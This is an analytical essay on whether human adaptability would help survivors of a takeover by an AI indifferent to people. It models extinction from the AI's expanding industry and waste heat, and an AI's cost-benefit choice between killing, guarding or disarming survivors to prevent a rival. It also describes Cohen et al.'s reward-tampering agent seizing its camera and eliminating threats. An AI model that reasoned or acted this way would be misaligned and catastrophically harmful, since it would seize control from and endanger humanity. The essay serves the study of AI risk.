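# Whether human adaptability matters if an indifferent AI would still remove survivors

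## What the question is, and the terms it needs

AI risk researchers disagree about what would happen to people if an AI indifferent to them took control of the world. Some expect part of humanity to survive, because more than eight billion people live on Earth, many of them in deserts, on remote islands or in the Arctic, and people have long changed their food and shelter when conditions worsened. Others answer that surviving the first disaster would not help those people much, because the AI would still be there and would have reasons to kill whoever was left.

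In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, wrote that his team started from the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. The team found ways an AI might do it, but all would be very hard, and Vermeer added that none could happen by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's central claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die."

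The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported what two prominent safety researchers wrote that week. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said AI "could kill all humans". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better safeguards, and said "most people could die" if that happened. The difference between "all" and "most" depends in good part on whether anyone could adapt, and on what the AI would do about the people who did.

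### Indifference, and the two ways it could kill

An indifferent AI is one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to whether people live. In a takeover, AIs seize effectively all power against their makers' intentions. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses a slightly narrower definition, which excludes an AI that some group of people still controls and an AI that gains its power through deals with people and largely keeps those deals. Most of the debate concerns a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task, because a weaker system might fail to take over.

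An indifferent AI would probably be built by mistake. Developers train a modern AI system on data and reinforce the behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the resulting goals may differ from the ones they intended. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, the Cambridge researcher Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable but imperfectly aligned system that bypasses human oversight and alters the environment on a large scale, killing people because its goals give no weight to their survival. The system wouldn't have to hate people, just as a builder who drains a pond doesn't have to hate the frogs in it. Complete indifference is a disputed assumption, though. Redwood Research thinks that even an AI misaligned enough to take over might care about people a little.

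An AI indifferent to people would not necessarily leave them alone, because it would still have reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, material and machines, and harder to reach if the AI pursuing it is switched off.

Each of those reasons leads to a different kind of death. Side-effect extinction happens when everyone dies from changes the AI makes for other purposes, such as heat from its factories, lost sunlight or lost land. Deliberate removal happens when the AI kills people because they are a risk or an obstacle to it. Adaptability, people's capacity to stay alive under changed conditions, is an answer to the first but much less obviously to the second. For example, being able to grow food without sunlight would not protect a family from an AI that was searching for them.

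### What adaptability consists of

People would need to eat. Resilient foods are those they could go on producing with little sunlight, in a damaged climate or without working infrastructure. The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine (2025)* surveys them, and Existential Crunch's *Resilient foods* describes the two disasters they are meant for. In one, volcanic or similar particles block the sun and crop yields fall by up to about 90 percent. In the other, the power grid and the infrastructure that depends on it fail. Options include seaweed, single-cell protein grown from natural gas, quickly built greenhouses, and cold-tolerant crops moved to places where they can still grow. Stopping the use of crops for biofuel and most animal feed would also free a great deal of food.

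ALLFED has done the most to promote resilient foods. Its *What are resilient foods?* holds that everyone on Earth could still have enough to eat after a global catastrophe, but only if people develop the foods and systems together beforehand. A takeover would remove much of that cooperation, along with the gas fields and ports. The food research therefore seems to support the claim that some people could survive a takeover, but not that everyone could have enough to eat. The smoke of a nuclear war would dim the sun for years, whereas an AI's expanding industry would keep changing the planet for as long as it grew.

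A refuge is a place, such as an island, a bunker or a submarine, meant to keep a group alive through a catastrophe. Remote populations serve a similar purpose without planning to. AISafety.info, a volunteer and specialist project that explains AI risk, gives the argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that large numbers of people already live in harsh and distant places and could live through a nuclear or biological strike. They would pose no threat that made them worth hunting, the argument goes, as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. Rebuilding is part of what people usually mean by human resilience, so the ability that would restore the species might also draw the AI's attention.

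Some evidence supports the general claim that people are hard to wipe out. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. He cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards carry less than a one in 870,000 chance of extinction per year. He also cites a caution that modern civilisation has fragilities the estimate leaves out. A more important limit for the present question is that the estimate is based on hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids, which do not go on to target survivors.

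### Two chances, multiplied

A small formula keeps the two dangers apart. Let *s* be the chance that some people outlast the side effects of the AI's projects. Let *r* be the chance that the AI then removes them, given that there is somebody left to remove. Then

chance of survival = *s* × (1 − *r*)

Better foods and refuges raise *s*, but how much that helps depends on *r*. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

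| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.6 | Gain from adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Adaptability triples the chance of survival in both rows, but it adds 36 percentage points in the upper row and four in the lower. It would be worth nothing only if removal were certain (*r* = 1). Someone who thinks removal is very likely but not certain should make the weaker claim that adaptability is worth little, which is easier to defend.

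The table also holds *r* fixed while *s* rises, and that may be wrong. Suppose the preparations that raise *s* from 0.2 to 0.6 leave behind larger and better-equipped groups, which the AI is more likely to act against. If *r* rose from 0.1 to 0.7 as a result, the chance of survival would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, the same as before. If *r* rose any further, preparing would have lowered the chance of survival. How people survive could therefore matter as much as how many do. A fishing village and an armed bunker full of computer engineers might add the same amount to *s* but very different amounts to *r*.

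### Lasting survival, delay, and life without power

The formula gives one number for "survival", but that word covers outcomes that people would value very differently. In the best outcome, survivors and their descendants go on living for as long as they might have otherwise. In another, survivors hold out for a winter or a century and then die of the same cause.

Critics of RAND have delayed extinction in mind. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI would be in no hurry. Once people have lost control they will probably not get it back, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This means that *r* depends on the length of time considered. If the AI had a 1 percent chance each year of removing the remaining people (another invented number), the chance that they were still alive after a century would be 0.99^100,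 or about 37 percent. After three centuries it would be about 5 percent. Even a small yearly risk turns nearly all survival into delay if it stays constant. But the risk could fall, since an AI whose position had become unassailable might have less and less reason to remove a few villages. If the risk fell fast enough, some chance of lasting survival would remain however long one waited.

Delay also has some value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that humanity will end at some point whatever happens, so extinction alone cannot define an existential catastrophe; what matters is that it comes too early. She is defining a term, but her point applies here too. Two more generations of life would mean a great deal to the people who lived them, but would be very little compared with the future that had been lost.

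The remaining possibility is that people stay alive with no power or freedom. Redwood Research describes a case in which an AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. Their survival then depends on the AI and has little to do with their own adaptability. In a related case, guarding, the AI watches and disarms survivors instead of killing them. Soares doubts that an AI would do this. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building a rival AI. The formula would count guarded people as survivors, because *r* covers only killing.

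Whether confined survivors have escaped existential catastrophe depends on the definition. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US government, lists several. The US statute that commissioned the assessment defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition also includes events that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. If a few million people survived in a guarded enclosure they could never leave, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the statute's.

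### How few people count as extinct

Extinction in its plain sense means that no person is left alive, and several people in this debate use it that way. Vermeer's team was interested only in the death of every human. Redwood Research asks whether a takeover would cause literally every human to die within 300 years.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which paid experts and practised forecasters to estimate the chances of various disasters, used a looser threshold. It counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is looser still. It covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and gives no figure.

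For most disasters the choice of definition hardly matters. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, as Vermeer works out in Scientific American, and nobody would call that extinction. But adaptability has its effect among the last few thousand people, which is where the definitions disagree. If 4,000 people were alive on cold southern islands after an AI's industry had ruined everywhere else, and the AI ignored them, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's rule, whether or not the AI later removed them. By the literal rule humanity would have survived so far, and whether it went extinct would depend on *r*. Vermeer would go further, since he thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

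The population must fall below 5,000 before it reaches zero, so a consistent forecaster cannot give literal extinction a higher chance than the tournament's version, and might give it a much lower one. The difference would be that forecaster's estimate of the chance that the population falls below 5,000 but some people survive. The tournament asked only for the chance of a fall below 5,000.

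## An indifferent AI whose industry keeps growing

Most disasters stop when they run out of what sustains them. Armies run short of soldiers, epidemics run short of people without immunity, and the survivors can start again. Nate Soares thinks an AI's industry would not stop in this way, and that an AI with no interest in people would kill them all without aiming to.

### Energy in the living world

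Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could burn plants and animals for their chemical energy and so carry out its plans sooner. He thinks even a small gain in speed could matter to an AI with ambitions in space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

A common reply is that the AI might ignore Earth and work elsewhere, because the living world holds very little energy compared with the sun. Soares gives two answers. First, the AI might enclose the sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's output. The biosphere would then freeze even if the AI had no use for it. Second, comparing the biosphere with the sun is a mistake, because the AI can harvest both. The biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it.

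Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives matching figures of about 10^7 joules of sunlight per square metre per day and about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in the biomass on an average square metre of land. The biomass on all of Earth's land would hold roughly 1.5 × 10^22 joules, or about 23 years of humanity's present energy use (own arithmetic).

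The energy stored in living things is worth collecting once, but the same land receives as much from the sun every ten days. An AI planning years ahead would therefore gain far more from the land and sunlight than from the living things. People who hide might avoid being used as fuel, but they would still lose the sunlight and soil they need to survive.

Paul Christiano, replying to the post, thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important than the Dyson sphere and easier to believe. He also thought complete indifference was a less likely cause of mass death than wars between AIs, killings by a weak AI during its takeover, or an AI whose goals conflicted with human survival in some other way. Soares answered that he had meant to defend only the claim that an AI would kill people if it were utterly indifferent to them. Whether an AI would be that indifferent needs its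 own argument, as does his further point that people might build a rival.

### An industry with no blast radius

The conditional claim still has to account for remote communities that a first strike might miss. AISafety.info argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that these communities would then have to live with everything else the AI did. A bomb's damage is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic by antibodies, but an industrial civilisation run by a superintelligence would be limited only by the matter and energy of the solar system.

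Distance protects people from a local disaster, but it does much less against a change in the air, the oceans or the sunlight, which would reach every island. Preparing is also hard when nobody knows which change is coming. AISafety.info suggests that the AI might scorch Earth with waste heat, or cool it almost to absolute zero because computers run more efficiently in the cold. A community prepared for one would be helpless in the other. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep Earth within that range.

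The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, argues in *The Problem* that an AI whose self-replicating machinery grew exponentially could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat, even if it were too powerful to regard people as a threat. Redwood Research also expects industrial expansion to kill people unless the AI is motivated enough to prevent it. The two groups agree on the physical danger but differ over how much an AI would care about people.

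### A model of the agent that strips a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the claim about indifference in a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may consume or produce resources. The regions affect one another only through the agent's shared pool of resources.

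The agent gives each region a value that depends on the region's state, and adds the values up:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent chooses the plan that gives the highest total value at the end. It is indifferent to a region if that region's value is the same in every possible state. If people live in a region *h* to which the agent is indifferent, the agent acts there only to increase the value of other regions.

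A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is the standard example, since they take energy to make and return it later. A cheap lunch must also be compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere, so it can borrow only resources that those plans leave idle.

Three theorems follow. If a compatible cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, at least one of the agent's best plans includes taking resources there. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan does. The last theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat. Let *u* be the best total it can reach in the other regions with nothing from *h*, let *u*⁺ be the total it can reach there with the proceeds of a cheap lunch in *h*, and let Δ be the largest difference that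 the state of *h* can make to the agent. Then it is certain to take resources from *h* whenever

*u*⁺ − *u* > Δ

For an indifferent agent Δ is zero, so any gain is enough. The agent leaves *h* alone only if working the region would use more resources than it returns, the agent has no use for the surplus, it has a better use for all its machines (at least for now), or it values the region as it stands at least as much as what it would gain. Abundant energy elsewhere is a reason to leave *h* alone only if the other sites keep all of the agent's machines busy.

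The theorems don't prove extinction, though, because taking resources from a region could mean a single mine in a single valley. To show complete stripping, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in *h*, which it ignores. As long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, every best plan burns all the bits in *h* or all but one, because if two remained, the agent could burn one more and use the energy to improve something it cares about. Similarly, a real AI would have reason to strip each further valley only if doing so yielded more resources than it used.

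In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the theorems about indifference plausible but hardly new, noting that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects to applying the same reasoning to AIs that do care about people. He argues that designers would choose how much weight region *h* gets and could make it large. They might also make the AI averse to risk, limit how much it can value anything, or forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI must end up indifferent, but they don't refute the conditional claim about what an indifferent AI would do, which the coffee example, if anything, supports.

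Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit other simplifications. Their agent is close to omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and their regions have sharp borders that real ones lack. The most relevant feature for survivors is how little the people in *h* affect the agent's calculation. They could change it by making the region harder to strip, or by offering the agent more in trade than it could take by force, which is hard to do against something far more powerful. Learning to live on less, such as by eating seaweed in a cave, does neither, so the agent gains just as much from stripping the land above.

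### What endurance is worth against doubling

Suppose that an AI's industry disturbs the conditions people depend on, and that the disturbance doubles every *T* years. If it starts at *D* and people can stand a level of *L*, they last for

*T* × log₂(*L* / *D*) years

People who can stand ten times as much gain *T* × log₂(10) of extra time, or about 3.3 doublings. A thousandfold improvement in endurance, far beyond anything that shelters or new foods promise, would gain about ten doublings, because each doubling adds as much industry as already exists.

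Waste heat is one way a growing industry could make Earth uninhabitable for people. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and energy from nuclear or fossil fuel adds to what the sun supplies. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* summarises a fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. This report's own calculation, below, takes its inputs from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which models the warming that growing civilisations cause on Earth-like planets.

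An industry that used as much energy as people do now would need about six doublings to release heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages 340 over the whole globe, day and night. Earth reflects about 30 percent of that and absorbs the remaining 238, or about 121,000 terawatts over its surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. One percent of that is about 1,200 terawatts, which is 59 times today's energy use, or 5.9 doublings.

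Six doublings of industrial energy use would do little harm through heat alone. In Balbi and Lingam's model, surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the total energy Earth takes in, so 1 percent more energy warms a planet at 288 kelvin by only about 0.7 °C. Later doublings would cause much more warming.

| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from the heat alone | Doublings from today |
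|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 5.9 |
| 8.6% | 6 °C | 9.0 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.0 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.1 |

Balbi and Lingam take the last three temperature thresholds from earlier research. A rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water. About three doublings separate 6 °C from 42 °C, slightly fewer than the 3.3 doublings that a tenfold increase in endurance would add.

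The extra time that tenfold endurance would give people depends on how fast the industry doubles. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, which doubles it every 35 years. At that rate, tenfold endurance would add more than a century. If the industry doubled every year, the same endurance would add a little over three years, and if it doubled every month, about a hundred days, which is barely one growing season.

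By the same arithmetic, MIRI's "few months" looks like an extreme case, at least for heat, although toxic waste could act sooner. To warm the planet by 6 °C within three months, an industry that began with all of today's energy use would have to double every ten days. Some microbes and water plants multiply faster than that, but power stations never have. If the AI started with a thousandth of today's energy use, it would need ten more doublings. The argument would still hold if the process took years or decades.

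The model leaves out climate feedbacks, so Balbi and Lingam regard its warming as an underestimate. It would overestimate the warming from solar power, because sunlight that panels absorb would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. In the extreme case, perfectly black panels over the whole globe would cause about 27 °C of warming by the same formula. But people would starve long before they overheated, because the panels would take all the light.

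The same physics applies to any civilisation. Balbi and Lingam find that one on an Earth-like planet whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. People would presumably slow down as their own homes became unbearable, whereas an indifferent AI would stop to protect its machines. Heat-driven power plants work a little better in cool surroundings, but not by enough to help. An ideal engine with a hot side at 900 kelvin converts 68 percent of its heat to work on today's Earth and 63 percent on one 42 °C hotter.

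### Where growth might stop

The argument requires only about a dozen doublings of industry from today's level, or fewer if something other than heat kills people first. If industry levelled off after five doublings, the world would be warmer and dirtier, but people could probably still live in it. It therefore matters whether a particular AI has a reason to stop early, and three kinds of AI might.

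**An AI with limited aims.** An AI might have a finite goal, such as running one research station, so that its industry would grow to some size and stay there. Adaptability would then matter a lot, because people would only have to withstand a fixed level of damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is equally likely to stop at any point in the next twelve doublings of its industry. People who can withstand six doublings would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. People with ten times their endurance could withstand 9.3 doublings and would have a 78 percent chance. If side effects were the only threat, those who survived would go on surviving, because the damage would not get any worse.

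But an AI with a finite goal could still keep expanding its industry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume Earth to build computers for the search. It would need only one proof, but the effort has no obvious limit. An AI could also keep using energy to become more certain that it had succeeded. Designers could instead build an AI that accepts any good-enough plan, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe either, since one good-enough plan is to build a second AI that does maximise. An AI that limited its means as well as its ends would save people, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably.

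Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that computers might be easier to cool in space, and sunlight easier to collect in the asteroid belt. An AI might therefore build its first factories on Earth and almost everything after that in space. If it left after energy use had doubled four times from today's level, its waste heat would have warmed Earth by only about 0.2 °C. Survivors would be left on a polluted planet that the AI no longer used, and they could survive in the long term. This is close to the situation that resilient foods and refuges are meant for.

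If an indifferent AI moved its industry off Earth, people could survive there indefinitely only if it also left them their sunlight. Otherwise the move would give them more time, possibly a lot more. The AI would first have to leave Earth's resources behind while they were still worth harvesting, and in the model an indifferent agent does that only while all its machines have something better to do. Its industry in space would have the same reason to keep growing, and its collectors around the sun would eventually take the light that crops need. Whether Earth also froze would depend on where the collectors sat, because they would give off the captured energy as heat. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so the AI would lose very little by sparing that light, but an AI that gave people no weight at all would have no reason to give up even that much. Without sunlight, people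 living on protein grown from natural gas would last as long as their gas and equipment did.

An AI's goals might penalize large changes to the world. In the model, Δ is large for such an AI, and the present state of the region is the best one. It could be indifferent to people and still protect the conditions they need, much as someone who cares only about an old building protects the bats in its roof. If it tried to keep the world as it is today, people would hardly need to adapt. But taking over the world is itself a very large change, so such an AI might seldom attempt it.

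An AI might also want to preserve nature. AISafety.info's *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* treats this as an edge case, in which a system is misaligned with people but values nature for its own sake. The same page reports that people directly influence nearly 90 percent of plant growth on land and 80 percent of the world's tree cover. An AI that wanted nature undisturbed would find people to be the main disturbance. Survivors who cleared forest for cold-tolerant crops, or drilled for gas to feed bacteria, would be making changes that it worked to undo. Small numbers of foragers might last indefinitely under such an AI, but a farming society that recovered and spread probably would not.

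## Removing survivors who could build a rival AI

An AI's growing industry would kill the people who could not adapt to it, but the AI might also have a reason to kill those who could. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be able to hurt the first. Soares gave this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* as a separate reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. It would hold even if the AI had no use for anyone's body, land or sunlight.

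This is an argument for setting *r*, the chance that the AI removes whoever is left, close to 1 in the formula for the chance of survival.

### Whether a second superintelligence would matter

Soares grants that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but they might build another superintelligence, which could be a real problem for it. The AI could protect itself by making all its infrastructure robust against whatever people might build, or it could kill them, which Soares thinks is probably easier. He adds in a footnote that the AI would kill people to stop them from creating other AIs even before it had a better use for the matter in their bodies.

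Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could build another superintelligence if the first left them alone, free, and still in possession of their computers. This is more plausible just after a takeover, while the laboratories, chip factories and engineers are still there, than ten years later. Survivors scattered over cold islands might be left alone and free, but they would have few computers and little time to spare from finding food.

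In the book's argument, the first superintelligence could lose an enormous amount to a rival without being defeated or even attacked. The two might agree on a treaty, but the first would then have to share. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why it would settle for half the galaxy when it could have prevented the rival from existing.

How likely that loss is depends on how far ahead the first AI is. When Christiano suggested that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, a takeover is more likely, but a rival that survivors started twenty years later is less dangerous, because the first AI would have twenty years of its own research and all the world's factories. Soares could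 answer that the first AI also started small and beat a much larger opponent, but humanity didn't know what to look for, and the first AI would. The danger from a rival therefore seems greatest in the first months or years, while the AI's lead is still small.

Other powerful AIs may also exist already. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that some of them might resist a takeover. He reports the reply in the book's online supplement, which is that people would not know how to steer any of those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so the agents might collude and leave people out. Both possibilities weaken the case for hunting survivors. If other AIs are resisting, the superintelligence has rivals whether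 or not it kills the survivors. If the AIs have colluded, an AI that survivors built on salvaged machines would start late and be weak.

Soares's comparison also leaves out easier choices, such as destroying the computers and the factories that make them. He weighs killing people against making every factory and power station proof against a future superintelligence, which is about the most demanding precaution there is. The book concludes only that the threat of a rival would give the AI a motive to relieve people of "their more dangerous toys, the nuclear weapons and the computers". It says that people would die separately, from what the AI was doing with Earth. (Nuclear weapons are on the list because fallout makes it harder to manufacture precise electronics, even for an AI that has buried its machines.) The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, gives two central answers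 to people who hope for mercy, and neither is about rivals: people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

The 2023 post therefore makes a stronger claim about survivors than the 2025 book needs. If the AI only confiscated computers, people who could live without them would still be alive, and their adaptability would again affect whether they survived whatever the AI's industry did next.

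### The price of guarding people

Soares is doubtful about guarding survivors because the people under watch would be trying to defeat the monitoring. He asked why the AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on advanced AI for many years, disputed this in the comments. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards would use little energy compared with what people need as food anyway, and they could also staff the place where people lived. They would need no new technology, because they would be copies of the AI and robots that the rest of its society already used. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

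The AI's choice can be written as an inequality. Let *K* be what killing people costs the AI, including anything useful that it loses when they die. Let *G* be the cost of guarding them, *p* the extra risk that people under guard produce a rival anyway, and *L* what the AI would lose if they did. An indifferent AI kills people if

*K* < *G* + *p* × *L*

Christiano's figures can be used in the right-hand side, with everything measured as a share of the resources the AI could ever have. *L* is one half, from the book's remark about splitting the galaxy. With *G* at a trillionth and *p* at one in a billion, the guards use 10^-12 of those resources and the expected loss from the remaining risk is 5 × 10^-10, which is 500 times larger. Christiano gave both figures as upper limits, and a serious inconvenience is usually much less than losing half of everything, so the true total is probably far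 smaller. Still, the example shows that the two sides differ over *p*, which is what Soares's remark about subversion concerns. Shulman and Christiano are mostly right that guards take few resources.

A rough calculation supports Shulman's claim that guarding people would take few resources, at least for an AI that has already grown large. If each of 8.3 billion people had ten guards, and each guard ran on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, the guards would need 8.3 terawatts. That is roughly one fifty-trillionth of the sun's output, but about 40 percent of all the energy people use today. An AI that had just taken over and controlled only Earth's existing power stations would therefore have to spend a large share of its energy on guarding everyone. Christiano makes a similar exception for weak AIs, which might find it hard to be sure people were no threat without killing them. After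 a disaster that left a million survivors, ten guards each would need only one gigawatt, the output of a single large power station.

However, even if guarding people took little energy, a completely indifferent AI could still kill them, because killing them could take even less. Suppose that killing everyone took as much energy as people now use in a year. Ten guards per person would use that much in about two and a half years, and the guarding would have to continue after that. Under the inequality, the AI would do better to kill people even if the guards were perfect and *p* were zero. Both options would use only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, but an AI with no other preference between them would still choose the one that used less, just as a shopper buys the cheaper of two identical pencils.

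Shulman and Christiano need the AI to have some reason to keep people alive, though a very small one would be enough. Christiano argues that when the resources involved are this small, even a tiny preference for or against people's survival outweighs them. He expects many AIs to have such a preference. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's supplement, counters that the AI would have to care in precisely the right way. An indifferent AI might still have practical reasons to spare people, and Shulman mentions trade, science, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react to the killing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would be useful for long. They think it would be very strange if a person could turn 100 watts into more value for a superintelligence than it could get from the same power itself. According to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*,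 also from the supplement, people would have to be the best available means to something the AI wanted.

People plainly would be useful to the AI in one period, early in a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI would not kill the people who run the power plants it depends on until machines could replace them. *K* might therefore be very high in that period, because killing workers would mean losing electricity. Survivors may be in the most danger just after that, when robots have taken over the work but the AI is still small enough to worry about guards and rivals.

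### Taking the computers and leaving the people

The inequality treats people as a single group, but after a catastrophe the AI would face many small, very different groups. It could also take a group's computers and then leave the group alone, which takes fewer resources than guarding it permanently but leaves a larger risk that it builds a rival AI.

The table compares two groups using invented numbers. The unit is the resources used by one drone patrol, and a rival would cause the AI a loss of a trillion units. Each cell gives the resources used directly, then the remaining risk multiplied by that loss. Villagers without computers have a 1 in 100 billion chance of ever producing a rival, and guards cut that to 1 in a trillion. For a bunker of computer engineers, the chance is 1 in a million without guards and 1 in 10 million with them. The bunker is also harder to break into.

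| | Kill | Guard | Take computers and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing village | 1,000 | 5,000 + 1 | 200 + 10 |
| Bunker of engineers | 50,000 | 20,000 + 100,000 | 20,000 + 1,000,000 |

The AI has no feelings about the engineers or the villagers. It kills the engineers but leaves the villagers alone only because looking for their few computers takes 210 units in all, while killing them would take 1,000.

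The villagers' safety depends on how much the AI stands to lose to a rival. If it would lose a thousand times more, its loss from leaving the villagers alone would be 10,200 units, and it would kill them too. A galaxy is worth far more than a trillion drone patrols, so the villagers would be safe only if their chance of ever producing a rival were correspondingly smaller. The AI would also have to be confident that the chance was that small. It might know that the villagers could not build a superintelligence this century, but their descendants would have a long time to learn.

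The AI could let survivors live and stop their descendants whenever they started to industrialise. Rebuilding an industry that can make computer chips would take generations and require mines, smelters, power stations and roads that an AI could see from orbit. Checking once every ten years might be enough, and each check would take almost no resources. People could live this way for a very long time. When Shulman raised a similar outcome, Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology forever, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

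### When no risk is small enough to ignore

The villagers survive in the example because the AI has better uses for its drones. Some agents might never have a better use for theirs. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes one such agent, an advanced one that learns its goal from a reward signal.

In their main example, a box displays a number showing how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out whether it is being rewarded for the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two are normally the same, so past experience can't settle the question, but the agent can test it by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so an agent that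 wants reward has a reason to take control of the camera and keep control for as long as possible.

The agent can never be completely certain of keeping control of the camera. Another defence would always make it slightly less likely that somebody would take the camera back, and every defence takes energy. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that the agent would do well to eliminate potential threats and use all available energy to protect its computer. People are a potential threat, and they need some of that energy to grow food.

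An agent like this cares only about the probability that it keeps control, so *K*, its loss from killing the villagers, is measured in that probability rather than in energy. Spending energy on killing them adds to *K* only if the same energy would have protected the camera better in some other way. Once the agent has a whole star's power and one camera to protect, few better uses are left. *K* then falls towards zero, while the risk from the villagers, however small, stays above zero.

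The conclusion relies on strong assumptions. The agent must plan rationally over a long period and be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its situation. Its training must not have strongly biased it towards the goal its designers meant. It must be able to test its hypotheses with little loss, and act on the world in enough ways to beat people in a contest if winning is possible. It must also seek the highest chance of success it can get, not merely a high one. Cohen and his colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future. An agent content with a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its camera would have no reason to search for villagers on a remote island.

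Even a perfect maximiser might have reason to spare survivors, because if it counts every risk, however small, it must also count the small risks that come with killing them. It might provoke someone it had not noticed, destroy information it later needed, or one day meet a powerful civilisation that disapproved. These are versions of the considerations Shulman lists, and they become more important as the risk from survivors shrinks. Nobody has a way to say whether they outweigh the tiny risk of leaving survivors alive. The most one can conclude is that a maximiser would not spare survivors just because they were nearly harmless.

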